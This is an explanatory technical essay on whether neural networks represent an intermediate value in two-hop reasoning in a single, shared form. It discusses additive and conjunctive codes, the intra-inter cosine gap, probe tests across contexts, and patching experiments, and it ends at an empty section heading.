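# Whether neural networks represent an intermediate value in one way when several reasoning paths lead to it

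## Intermediate values and what it means to represent one in a single way

Some questions take two steps to answer, and the second step uses the result of the first, called the intermediate value. To give the birth year of Barack's wife, one has to work out that his wife is Michelle and then recall that she was born in 1964. Michelle is the intermediate value, and she appears in neither the question nor the answer. Other questions have the same intermediate value, such as one about the birth year of the author of *Becoming*.

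A neural network is a program that computes with a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Such a network can often answer a two-step question, such as when Barack Obama's wife was born, without writing out the first step. If it does this by first identifying Michelle Obama, some pattern of activity inside it represents her. The same pattern might appear when the network is asked when the author of *Becoming* was born, or the two questions might produce unrelated patterns.

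Both networks could answer every training question correctly, but they would differ on questions that combine familiar steps in a new way. They would also look quite different to a researcher examining their internals. Most evidence about which network training produces comes from small networks and artificial tasks, where the researcher knows every intermediate value and controls which combinations appear in training.

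### The two-hop task

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, built a task with little in it besides the two steps. An input consists of three tokens, x1, x2 and x3 (a token is one symbol from a fixed list). The answer t is another token:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

The intermediate value is b = f1(x1, x2). Both f1 and f2 are lookup tables with random entries, so a network cannot exploit regularities such as x1 + x2 = x2 + x1. Here is a possible f1 for just five tokens. The numerals only name the tokens.

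| x1 ↓ / x2 → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | **4** |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | **4** | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Three pairs, (1, 2), (3, 5) and (5, 2), give b = 4. Suppose that f2(4, 3) = 1 and f2(4, 5) = 2. Then the inputs (1, 2, 3), (3, 5, 3) and (5, 2, 3) all have the answer 1, and if the third token is 5 instead, they all have the answer 2. Which of the three pairs produced the 4 doesn't affect the answer. Chang and colleagues call such pairs functionally equivalent. Many of their experiments use 50 tokens, so there are 2,500 pairs and 50 possible values of b, or about 50 pairs per value. In the standard version of the task, the training examples contain only inputs and final answers, not b.

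The example of Barack's wife comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which studies the same structure using facts. An atomic fact links a head entity h to another entity by a relation, as in (Barack, wife, Michelle). A two-hop question gives h and two relations, r1 and r2. The first relation leads from h to the bridge entity b, and the second leads from b to the answer t. In the same notation as before, b = f1(h, r1) and t = f2(b, r2). Here both steps use the same store of facts, so f1 and f2 are one function, whereas Chang and colleagues use two separate tables. A second difference is that the network trains on the atomic facts by themselves as well as on two-hop questions, so the bridge entity does appear as an answer in training.

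### Where a transformer could hold the value

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, first turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next as a series of additions. Each layer in turn adds an update to the vector at every token's position. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each position's vector separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

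The main network of Chang and colleagues has 8 layers, so a three-token input produces 24 hidden states, each made up of 768 numbers. Wang and colleagues write S[5, r1] for the state after layer 5 at the position of r1.

Attention in these networks lets the state at a position draw only on that position and earlier ones, because the network is trained to predict the next token and looking ahead would reveal that token. In the worked example, the states at the second position therefore depend only on x1 and x2. Changing x3 from 3 to 5 leaves them exactly the same. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that, in factual questions, the state at r1 is therefore identical whether the question stops there or continues with a second relation.

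This makes the second position a natural place to look for b. It is the earliest position where both x1 and x2 are available, and any difference between two states there must come from the pair. But a network may not compute b there. It could wait until the third position, or learn an answer for each whole triple and never compute b. Similarly, a recurrent network, which updates a single hidden state token by token, may or may not represent b in its state after the second token.

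### Three senses of "unified", and the alternative

In the strictest sense, the network has a unified representation of 4 if its state at the second position is the same vector for all three pairs that give 4. Training seldom produces exact equality, so researchers measure how close the states are, for example with the intra-inter cosine gap, which compares the similarity of states within a group to the similarity of states in different groups.

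The states may also share one part and differ in the rest. Suppose each is a sum u(b) + w(c), where u depends only on the value and w only on the context, which here could be x2. Then (1, 2) gives u(4) + w(2) and (3, 5) gives u(4) + w(5), so both vectors contain the same contribution for 4. In this additive code, two values in two contexts form the corners of a parallelogram. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) takes this picture from neuroscience. One of its measures, the parallelism score, checks whether the direction that separates two values of a variable stays the same across conditions. Another tests whether a linear classifier trained under some conditions works under others. With an additive code, a classifier that picks out b when x2 = 2 should also work when x2 = 5, provided u and w lie along different directions.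 If they overlap, a change of context can look like a change of value.

The opposite case is a conjunctive code, in which every combination of value and context has its own unrelated vector v(b, c). The states for (4, 2) and (4, 5) then have no more in common than the states for two different values. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, give a formula that separates the codes. They studied words in grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, but the decomposition applies equally to values in contexts. Let M(b, c) be the average hidden state for value b in context c. Then

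M(b, c) = μ + α(b) + β(c) + γ(b, c)

where μ is the overall mean, α(b) is what the value contributes on average, β(c) is what the context contributes on average, and γ(b, c) is the remainder. If γ is zero everywhere, the code is additive, and if β is zero as well, each value has one vector. If γ accounts for nearly everything, the code is conjunctive.

Real networks combine additive and interaction parts. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction part, γ, in all six pretrained transformers they examined. They also trained small networks on artificial languages. When the language had no interaction between word and class, nonlinear networks still developed a detectable one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In the widest networks, this interaction made up only about half a percent of the representation. An exactly additive code is therefore unlikely, so it is more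 useful to measure how large each part is.

The codes also differ in how many dimensions they can use. For 50 values in 50 contexts, an additive code can use at most 98, while a conjunctive code can use up to 2,499. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar contrast in small transformers trained on sequences from five independent hidden processes. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions, and tracking all their joint states takes 242. The networks used about 10, even when they were large enough for the joint version, and early in training they tended towards the compact form even when it made their predictions worse. This suggests that networks generally tend towards additive codes. But none of the processes supplied an input to another, so the result does not show how networks represent an intermediate value.

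In a third sense of "unified", two states count as the same if the later layers use them in the same way, whatever their geometry. To test this, one can run the network on (1, 2, 5), replace the state at the second position with the one from (3, 5), and let the computation continue. If the answer is still 2, the two states are interchangeable in that run. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that the representation of a bridge entity should stay consistent whichever fact leads to it, which they call concept invariance. Their main test is a swap of this kind, which can succeed with vectors that differ, so it doesn't show that the vectors are the same, as the principle seems to require.

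*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the requirement exact. Two inputs count as interchangeable under a proposed account of the network only if swaps in both directions produce the outputs that the account predicts. The answer should stay the same when the two inputs have the same b, and change to match the swapped-in value when they don't. The second condition rules out a state that the later layers ignore. A set of inputs has a uniform representation when every pair in it passes this test.

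The links can also fall into separate groups. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3" and examined a state that seemed to hold the result. Swapping this state between inputs gave the predicted output about 78% of the time. Swaps worked well when "o1 and o2" had the same truth value for both inputs, but poorly when it differed. Someone who saw only the 78% average could easily have mistaken this for a noisy but unified representation.

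Identical vectors are always interchangeable. States in an additive code are interchangeable only if the context part does not affect what the later layers compute. Even a conjunctive code can pass a swap test if the later layers have learned the right response to each separate vector. A conjunctive code is likely to fail when a swap pairs a vector with an x3 that never accompanied it in training, so those swaps are the most informative.

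### When one input acts by two routes

In the task so far, each input has a single route to the answer:

x1 → b, x2 → b, b → t, x3 → t

Chang and colleagues also study a task, which they call Non-tree, with one more arrow:

x1 → b, x2 → b, b → t, x3 → t, x2 → t

Now t = f2(b, x2, x3), so x2 affects the answer both through b and directly. The pairs (1, 2) and (5, 2) still behave alike, since both give b = 4 and x2 = 2. The pair (3, 5) also gives b = 4, but its x2 is 5, so the second step looks up a different entry and the answer may differ. This is path ambiguity. In such tasks, researchers found states that group by b and x2 together instead of by b alone.

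The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 5) are different here as whole inputs to the second step, so keeping them separate is not a failure to merge states that ought to be the same. The task still allows a network to represent b in a common form alongside x2, as in an additive code, but the training answers no longer show that the two pairs have anything in common.

### Why the form of the value matters

Suppose that training includes (1, 2, 3), (3, 5, 3) and (3, 5, 5), and the test is (1, 2, 5). In training, the network gets from (1, 2) to 4, and from 4 and a final 5 to the answer 2, but it does the second step only with the 4 that came from (3, 5). If the network represents 4 in the same way for both pairs, what it learned from (3, 5, 5) carries over to the test. If the two representations are unrelated, the later layers receive a vector that they were never trained to combine with a final 5.

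*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a network that represented the same intermediate value in two ways. The task is to apply a chain of functions to one of eight symbols. One version splits the functions into two groups, trains on chains that each use a single group, and tests on chains that alternate between the groups. A modified transformer passed 95% accuracy on the new chains in only 8 of 25 runs. In a failed run, the two groups produced different vectors for the symbol 6, and each group had received only its own version during training. In successful runs, every symbol had a single representation across all the functions. This evidence is correlational, because the study compared runs and did not alter the vectors. However, the runs differed only in their random seed, and the failure is the one that separate representations would cause.

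The form also affects how easily researchers can read b from the network. Most tools for this assume that a value has one recognisable direction or vector. A conjunctive code may not have one, so a researcher could conclude that the network skips the first step when it actually computes b in many forms. Researchers can also miss a form shared across reasoning paths. The logit lens, a widely used tool, applies the network's output layer to a hidden state to see which token the state resembles. Chang and colleagues found that states can group tightly by b without resembling the token for b, in which case the logit lens misses them.

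### New combinations and the two usual test sets

Compositional generalisation is the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) give the example of a person who knows "pink" and "elephant" and can at once imagine a pink elephant. They analyse kernel models, which keep their internal features fixed and learn only how to weight them. For an input with two parts, such a model's output is a sum f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2), where f1 and f2 are learned scores for each part. The f12 term is specific to the pair and lets the model fit any training data. For a new pair, that term is missing, so only the two separate scores remain. The theorem is about outputs, but a conjunctive code for b has a similar weakness, since practice with one combination doesn't help with another.

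A "new combination" can be new data within a fixed task, which is what the two-hop experiments test, or a new sequence of functions, such as sorting a string and then filtering it after training only on other orders. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They also found that networks trained only on final answers appeared to generalise to new sequences when some training sequence computed the same overall function as the test sequence. Accuracy fell to near zero when the researchers removed that overlap. A score on "unseen combinations" therefore depends heavily on how the researcher chose those combinations.

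Two-hop studies usually report results on two test sets. The first contains known steps in new combinations. Chang and colleagues mark 70% of the entries in each table as seen and draw training data only from the inputs that use seen entries at both steps, about 61,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs. Their in-domain test uses inputs from this pool that were left out of training, like (1, 2, 5) above. Wang and colleagues likewise build two-hop questions from 95% of their atomic facts, the in-distribution facts, and hold some of these questions back from training for the test.

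Wang and colleagues build the second test set from the other 5% of facts, the out-of-distribution ones, which appear in training individually but never as part of a two-hop question. Later work by Ye and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues also mixes the two kinds of fact, using four test sets called Test-II, Test-OI, Test-IO and Test-OO. The first letter gives the kind of fact in the first hop, and the second letter gives the kind in the second.

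The corresponding set in Chang and colleagues contains inputs with at least one table entry that never occurred in training in any form. Since the entries are random, no learner could do better than guess, so the set works as a control. A network could work out the answers to the out-of-distribution questions of Wang and colleagues, however, because training supplied both facts, so a score at chance on those questions is a real failure to combine known facts.

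## Measuring whether hidden states group by value

The usual measure of how similar two hidden states are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random vectors of 768 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 between two states would be very unlikely to arise by chance if a network spread its states evenly in all directions. Many networks don't, so interpreting a cosine requires a baseline.

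### The intra-inter cosine gap

Chang and colleagues supply that comparison with the intra-inter cosine gap (IICG). To compute it, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose a layer and a position, such as layer 3 at x2, and record the hidden state there for many inputs.
2. Label each state with its value of b, looked up in the table for f1.
3. Average the cosine over all pairs of states with the same label.
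4. Average the cosine over all pairs of states with different labels.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

As a formula:

IICG = mean of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) where bᵢ = bⱼ, minus mean of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) where bᵢ ≠ bⱼ

If states with the same b have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 and states with different b have an average of 0.1, the gap is 0.7. Repeating the steps for each of 8 layers and 3 positions gives 24 scores, which Chang and colleagues display as a heatmap. The first position works as a check because the state there depends only on x1, which does not determine b, so the gap should be close to 0. In the two-hop task, grouping was strongest at the second position.

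The third position is harder to interpret, because inputs with the same b and x3 also have the same answer. A positive gap for b could therefore arise there because states group by answer. For tasks with more steps, Chang and colleagues therefore made a separate heatmap for each intermediate value and another for the final answer.

Chang and colleagues also compute the gap with finer labels, which put two states in the same group only if they match in both b and x2. If the states depend on b alone, the finer labels split groups whose members were already alike, and the gap hardly changes. If the network represents b differently for each x2, grouping by b alone mixes unrelated vectors, so the gap is low and the finer labels raise it. The researchers use this comparison to argue that networks trained on the Non-tree task form context-dependent states.

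### What the two groupings can and cannot separate

We can check this reasoning on idealised codes with known answers. The figures below are a worked example calculated from the definitions, not measurements from any network.

Suppose there are 50 values of b and 50 values of x2, and every combination is equally common. Give each value a vector u_b and each context a vector v_x2, all of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. An additive code is then

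h = a·u_b + c·v_x2, with a² = c² = 0.5

The cosine between two states is a² if they share only b, c² if they share only x2, a² + c² if they share both, and 0 if they share neither. Within a group based on b, most pairs have different x2 and a cosine of 0.5. One pair in 50 also shares x2 and has a cosine of 1, so the average is 0.51. Pairs from different groups average 0.01, so the gap is 0.50. With the finer labels, states in the same group are identical and pairs from different groups average 0.02, so the gap is 0.98.

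In a conjunctive code, each combination has its own perpendicular vector. A state of 768 numbers can't hold 2,500 exactly perpendicular vectors, but random vectors are close enough to perpendicular to give nearly the same averages. The table also includes two simpler cases, a state that contains only b and a state that contains only x2.

| State contains | Cosine: same b and x2 | Same b only | Same x2 only | Neither | Gap by b | Gap by (b, x2) |
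|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| b + x2 (additive) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| separate vector for each (b, x2) (conjunctive) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The finer labels raise the gap for the additive code from 0.50 to 0.98, even though every state with a given b contains the same u_b. A higher gap under the finer grouping therefore doesn't by itself show that b lacks a common part. The gap under the coarser grouping is more informative. Here it is about a², the share of the state's squared length that comes from the value, so it is 0.5 for the additive code and close to 0 for the conjunctive one.

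The last row shows a more basic problem. A state can score high without containing any information about b, since one that contains only x2 has a gap by (b, x2) of 0.98. Every transformer trained on this task has such states, because before the first layer the vector at the second position encodes only the token x2 and usually its position.

Repeated states can inflate the finer score too. With 50 tokens, each combination of b and x2 has about one matching x1 on average. If the sample contains many inputs that differ only in x3, roughly half of the comparisons within a group are between inputs with the same x1 and x2. Their states at the second position are identical whatever the network has learned, because x3 comes later. Counting each pair (x1, x2) once removes these comparisons.

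A cleaner test uses the four cosine columns to compare pairs that share b with pairs that don't. If the cosine is higher for pairs that share b when x2 is the same, the state contains information about b. If it is higher when x2 differs, part of that information is represented the same way across contexts. The conjunctive code meets only the first condition, and the additive code meets both.

Representational similarity analysis, a method common in neuroscience, makes such comparisons systematically. The researcher measures the similarity of every pair of states and correlates these values with the similarities that each hypothesis predicts. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) applies the method to networks trained on toy languages, using one set of predictions based only on hidden classes of meaning and another based only on whether two inputs have the same output label. For the two-hop task,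 three hypotheses could predict that states are similar when they share b, when they share x2, or only when they share both. Adding the same amount to every measured similarity does not change the correlation, so a constant similarity between all states does not affect the result.

### Cohesion and alignment

For questions about facts, Ye and colleagues measure how close each state is to the centre of its group. They use the state after layer 5 at r1, where their swaps of states between questions indicated that the network holds the bridge entity. For a bridge entity b, let I_b be the states from questions whose first hop is an in-distribution fact, and let O_b be those whose first hop is an out-of-distribution fact. The centroid c_b is the average of the states in I_b. The two scores are:

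ID cohesion(b) = mean of cos(h, c_b) over all h in I_b

OOD alignment(b) = mean of cos(h, c_b) over all h in O_b

Ye and colleagues average each score over all bridge entities. Suppose the fact about who Barack's wife is is in-distribution and the fact about who wrote *Becoming* is out-of-distribution. Alignment then measures whether the second fact, which training never used inside a two-hop question, leads to a state like those the in-distribution facts produce for Michelle. Each score rose during training along with accuracy on the matching kind of test question.

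Unlike the IICG, these scores do not compare an entity's states with those of other entities. If all of a network's states are alike, cohesion is high for all of them, even if the network does not distinguish between entities. A simple control would be to also compare each state with the centroid of a different entity.

Group size also affects cohesion, because each state in I_b contributes to the centroid it is compared with. For n unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cohesion is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for a group of 4 and 0.14 for a group of 50. Out-of-distribution states do not contribute to the centroid, so unrelated ones have an alignment of about 0. Cohesion can therefore exceed alignment even if all the states are unrelated. Changes in a score over training are safer to interpret than a difference between the two scores at one point in training, because the groups stay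 the same size.

### What plots add

An average cosine can hide how the states are arranged. Suppose half of the contexts produce one vector for a value and the other half produce a second, perpendicular vector. About half of the pairs of states with the same b then have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so the average is about 0.5. This is close to the average for the additive code, but here the value has two unrelated forms. The failed runs that Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber described had a split of this kind. A histogram of the individual cosines would reveal the split, and a plot of the states might too.

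Researchers draw such plots in two main ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the states vary most and plots each state's position along the first two. Chang and colleagues used PCA to plot the layer 3 states at x2 and marked each point by its b. Points with the same b lay together. Multidimensional scaling places the states on a plane so that the distance between each pair of points matches the distance between the two states as closely as possible. Ye and colleagues used it to plot the states of one randomly chosen bridge entity, with 1 minus the cosine as the distance. Such a plot can show whether the out-of-distribution states form a tight group of their own or lie scattered, which the alignment score alone may not reveal.

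A plot in which the values overlap is weaker evidence. If 50 values have 50 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the differences among them spread evenly over 49 dimensions. A two-dimensional plot can then show only about 4% of the variation, and many of the values will overlap in it even though they are distinct in the full space.

### Shared parts and dominant dimensions

Real hidden states often share a large component, whatever the input. If we add the same vector, perpendicular to the original states and with nine times their squared length, to every state in the additive example, the average cosine becomes about 0.95 for states with the same b and 0.90 for the others. The gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05, even though the network represents b exactly as before. Subtracting the average state from every state before computing the cosines restores the original gap.

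Shared parts of this size do occur. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), which describes an attempt to add a memory to an existing language model, reports a cosine of 0.99 between the hidden states for "wife" and "brother". The model still continued "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently, so the states did differ, but only slightly compared with what they shared. The amount of sharing varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the states for different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.85 within a group would therefore indicate strong grouping in the first two models and almost none in the third.

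A few dimensions can also dominate the cosine. It is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for four pretrained transformers. In two layers of one of them, XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 supplied at least 99% of the average cosine between random words. They call such dimensions "rogue dimensions".

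A dimension that is large but nearly constant does limited harm, since it raises all cosines by about the same amount. A dimension that varies widely is more harmful because it determines which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension in layer 11 of BERT, the cosines from the other 767 accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the original cosines. When they deleted three dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2, the cosines from the rest accounted for 23%. Yet removing the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the words those models predicted, so similarity scores in these layers mostly measured something the model barely used.

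Subtracting the average state removes constant offsets but leaves the highly variable dimensions unchanged, and it did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked best. It made the cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer. Replacing each entry by its rank within the vector also helped, though often less.

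These results come from models trained on ordinary text, where rogue dimensions often responded to full stops and to the first position in the input. The two-hop studies compare states at one position and use no punctuation, so their networks may have less of this problem. Recomputing the gap after standardising would be a quick check.

Cosines also discard the length of a vector. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a score that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct from how far its hidden states move between layers and over time. In reasoning models, replacing distance with cosine made the score much weaker, and one version often did worse than chance. In some other models, cosine did as well or better. The score measures movement rather than grouping, but these results show that length can carry information. Repeating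 the IICG calculation with ordinary distances would show whether cosines miss anything.

### Values that a probe can read and cosines miss

Even a corrected cosine gives most weight to whatever varies most in the hidden states, which may not be the intermediate value. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can give large weights to directions in which the states differ only slightly. The probe is a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. For each label, it computes a weighted sum of a state's entries, then picks the label with the highest sum.

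*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same states. Three chat models played 30 personas in long conversations, and each method had to identify the persona from one hidden state. The cosine method used the labels of the ten most similar states. In the scores below, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

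| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine, 10 dimensions taken from the probe | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, 10 dimensions of greatest variation (PCA) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The difference between probe and cosine persisted after the standard corrections for shared parts. Cosines worked much better when restricted to ten dimensions chosen using the labels, but slightly worse when restricted to the ten that PCA selected. The personas therefore differed mainly along directions that carry little of the total variation, so a PCA plot would not show these differences. When Sun and colleagues classified the sentiment of single sentences, however, the label-based dimensions gave little or no benefit.

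IICG could therefore be low even when b is easy to read from the states. If a² falls to 0.05 in the additive code, the gap by b also falls to 0.05. But every state still contains u_b, so without noise a probe for u_b would identify b every time.

The logit lens is also a probe, but its weights are fixed. In the networks of Chang and colleagues, it did not detect b after standard training, even though the states grouped by b. It detected b after they made two changes at once: they added all 2,500 one-step examples, in which the network had to output b, and used one table for both steps. The experiment therefore does not separate the effects of the two changes, but training the network to output b is the more likely cause.

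A value can also be readable from hidden states that do not group together. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity with the logit lens from 92% of the states that came from in-distribution facts early in training, but in their plot of one entity those states were still far apart.

### Testing a probe in new contexts

An ordinary probe has a weakness of its own: it can succeed on a conjunctive code. Let w(b, x2) be the separate vector for each combination, all of them perpendicular. For each value, the probe can use the sum of that value's vectors as its weights:

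weights for b = w(b, 1) + w(b, 2) + … + w(b, 50)

A state with value b matches exactly one term in this sum and no term in the sum for any other value, so the probe is always right, but only by learning each of the 50 forms of b separately. This requires about as many dimensions as there are combinations, which is easy to satisfy when there are few contexts or the network is large.

The results of Sun and colleagues leave this possibility open. Each persona discussed five topics, and the training and test halves of the data each contained every pairing of persona and topic, so the probe could have learned a separate form of each persona for each topic.

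The remedy is to train the probe on some contexts and test it on others, with every value appearing in both sets. An additive code should pass this test unless the directions for value and context overlap. A conjunctive code fails it. If the sum above includes only terms for x2 = 1 to 40, a state with x2 = 45 matches none of them, so the probe does no better than chance. For factual questions, one could train on people reached through the relation "wife" and test on the same people reached through "author".

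In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys as the animals responded to four images under two sets of rules, making eight conditions. The rules switched without warning. To test whether the neurons represented the current rules in a common form, they trained a classifier on three images under each set of rules and tested it on the fourth image under each. They averaged the results over all choices of training conditions and called this average "cross-condition generalization performance".

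Ordinary decoding and tests on new conditions gave very different results. Shortly after an image appeared, a classifier could read the current rules from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two equal groups. A classifier could read nearly all of these divisions from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, including many that had no meaning for the task. It did better than chance on new digits only for the two divisions that the network had learned to report.

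In the same study, the cross-condition test detected a common form of the rules in all three brain areas just before an image appeared. An analysis of clusters alone would have detected it only in the hippocampus. The prefrontal states also differed in other respects, so they did not form one tight group for each set of rules, but the difference between the two sets pointed in a similar direction across conditions. The IICG also measures clustering, so after a low score, a cross-condition test is needed before concluding that a common form is missing.

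A probe trained on few contexts may rely on features specific to them and fail a cross-condition test even though the hidden states share a common part across contexts. Chance results can also vary widely when there are few conditions, so Bernardi and colleagues compared their results with those from artificial data in which they moved each condition's states to a random location.

They also looked for a connection with behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for the rules was lower by 0.07 to 0.11, a significant drop in every area. Ordinary decoding showed no significant drop, but its estimates were much noisier. Its average still fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which in the two prefrontal areas was nearly as much as the cross-condition drop. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than it looks from the significance tests. The mistakes also only coincided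 with the change in the monkeys' neurons, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the common form guided the choices.

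## Testing whether the network uses the grouped states

Hidden states can group by b without affecting the network's answers. In the two-hop task, the network could recall a memorised answer for the whole triple at the third position without using the groups at the second. Training on atomic facts may also cause grouping. When the input is just "Barack, wife", the state at r1 must lead to the output Michelle, so states for Michelle may become similar even in a network that can't answer any new two-hop question.

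Researchers separate these cases by changing a hidden state and checking how this affects the output. In a technique called patching, they save a state from a run on one input and insert it at the same layer and position during a run on another. A successful patch means different things depending on where the replacement state comes from.

### Causal tracing

Chang and colleagues use a form of patching known as causal tracing, in which the replacement comes from an input with a different b. In the earlier worked example, f1(1, 2) = 4 and f2(4, 5) = 2. Suppose also that f2(3, 5) = 4. The test then takes three runs:

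1. In the clean run, the input is (1, 2, 5), so b = 4 and the answer t is 2.
2. In the corrupted run, the first two tokens change to a pair with a different b, such as (1, 1), which gives b = 3. The third token is still 5, so the answer t* is 4. The researcher saves every hidden state.
3. In the patched run, the input is (1, 2, 5) again, but one state, such as the one after layer 3 at x2, comes from the corrupted run.

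The indirect effect (IE) of that state is

IE = (p_patched(t*) − p_clean(t*)) / (p_corrupted(t*) − p_clean(t*))

where p(t*) is the probability that the network gives to the corrupted answer in each run. If this probability is 0.01 in the clean run, 0.97 in the corrupted run and 0.90 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.89 / 0.96, or about 0.93. A value near 1 means that replacing this one state changes the prediction almost as much as changing both tokens. A value near 0 means that the replacement hardly matters.

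Chang and colleagues computed the effect for every layer and position. States at x2 strongly affected the answer in the lower layers, where they also grouped by b. The same was true with 70, 100, 150 and 200 tokens, and grouped states also affected the answer in two tasks with three lookups each.

However, the test does not show that the network represents pairs with the same b in the same way. A network with an unrelated vector for every pair could also score close to 1, because inserting its vector for (1, 1) would produce the answer for (1, 1, 5) just as well. One result illustrates this limit. Chang and colleagues sorted test inputs by how much evidence the training data gave that their pairs were equivalent to others. States grouped more tightly where there was more evidence, but the pattern of indirect effects was similar throughout.

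Causal tracing also cannot distinguish b from the final answer at the last position. In the upper layers, the state at x3 may already contain the answer 4. Inserting that state would give an indirect effect near 1 even if the network had never computed b.

### Moving a state into another question

Ye and colleagues avoid this confusion by requiring a specific new answer. In their test, cross-query semantic patching, the replacement state comes from a source question (e1, r1, r2) and goes into a target question (e5, r6, r7). The steps are:

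1. Run the source question, such as "Barack, wife, birth year", and save the state at r1, which should represent Michelle.
2. Run the target question, such as "*Hamlet*, author, birthplace", whose normal answer is Stratford.
3. Replace the state at r6 ("author") with the saved state and let the run continue.
4. Count a success only if the output is r7(r1(e1)), the birthplace of Barack's wife, which is Chicago.

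To answer "Chicago", the network has to apply the target question's second relation to the source question's intermediate entity. Ignoring the patch would give "Stratford", and copying the source answer would give "1964".

At r1, cross-query patching is almost the same intervention as causal tracing. The state there can't depend on the relation that follows, so it doesn't matter that the source question ended in "birth year". The tests differ at the final position, where the patched state could carry the source question's answer. That would count as a failure in cross-query patching.

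In networks that had learned to answer new two-hop questions, most successful patches were at the r1 position in the middle layers. Earlier in training, when the networks had only memorised their examples, patching almost never succeeded at any layer or position.

A success shows that the later layers use the state as the result of the first hop, but not that they use every state for Michelle in the same way, because the test never compares two routes to her. If "Barack, wife, birthplace" was a training question, a network with a separate vector for "Barack, wife" could output Chicago because it had memorized the answer.

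### Swapping states for the same entity

Zhang and colleagues make that comparison. They take a two-hop question from the training set and replace the layer 5 state for its bridge entity with a state for the same entity from a different atomic fact. In "Barack, wife, birth year", for example, the replacement could come from "*Becoming*, author". The answer should still be 1964 if the two states are interchangeable, which is the third sense of "unified".

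An unchanged answer could also mean that the later layers don't use the state. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell. Early in training, the network may also retrieve the memorised answer directly, so the state at the second relation could already contain 1964 by layer 5, and the swap would come too late to affect the answer. To guard against this, they also replaced that state with one from a question with a different answer.

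The noise control is fairly weak. Noise may produce a vector unlike any the later layers received in training, so the drop shows that the position matters, but not that the network depends on a state for Michelle in particular. A real state for another person would be a better control because it should change the answer predictably. Li and colleagues require both results before calling two inputs interchangeable. Cross-query patching provides the missing result, though in a separately trained network of the same design.

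The source of the replacement matters too, because a network with a separate vector for each route could still pass any swap that recreates a training question. There are 38,000 in-distribution facts, and each leads to an entity with about 19 in-distribution facts of its own, so about 722,000 two-hop questions are possible. Training includes 273,600 of them, or 38%, so roughly four in ten swaps that use an in-distribution fact should recreate a training question. Swaps that use an out-of-distribution fact never do, because training leaves those facts out of two-hop questions. They are therefore the stricter test, and in these networks they began to succeed later in training than swaps with in-distribution facts.

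### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

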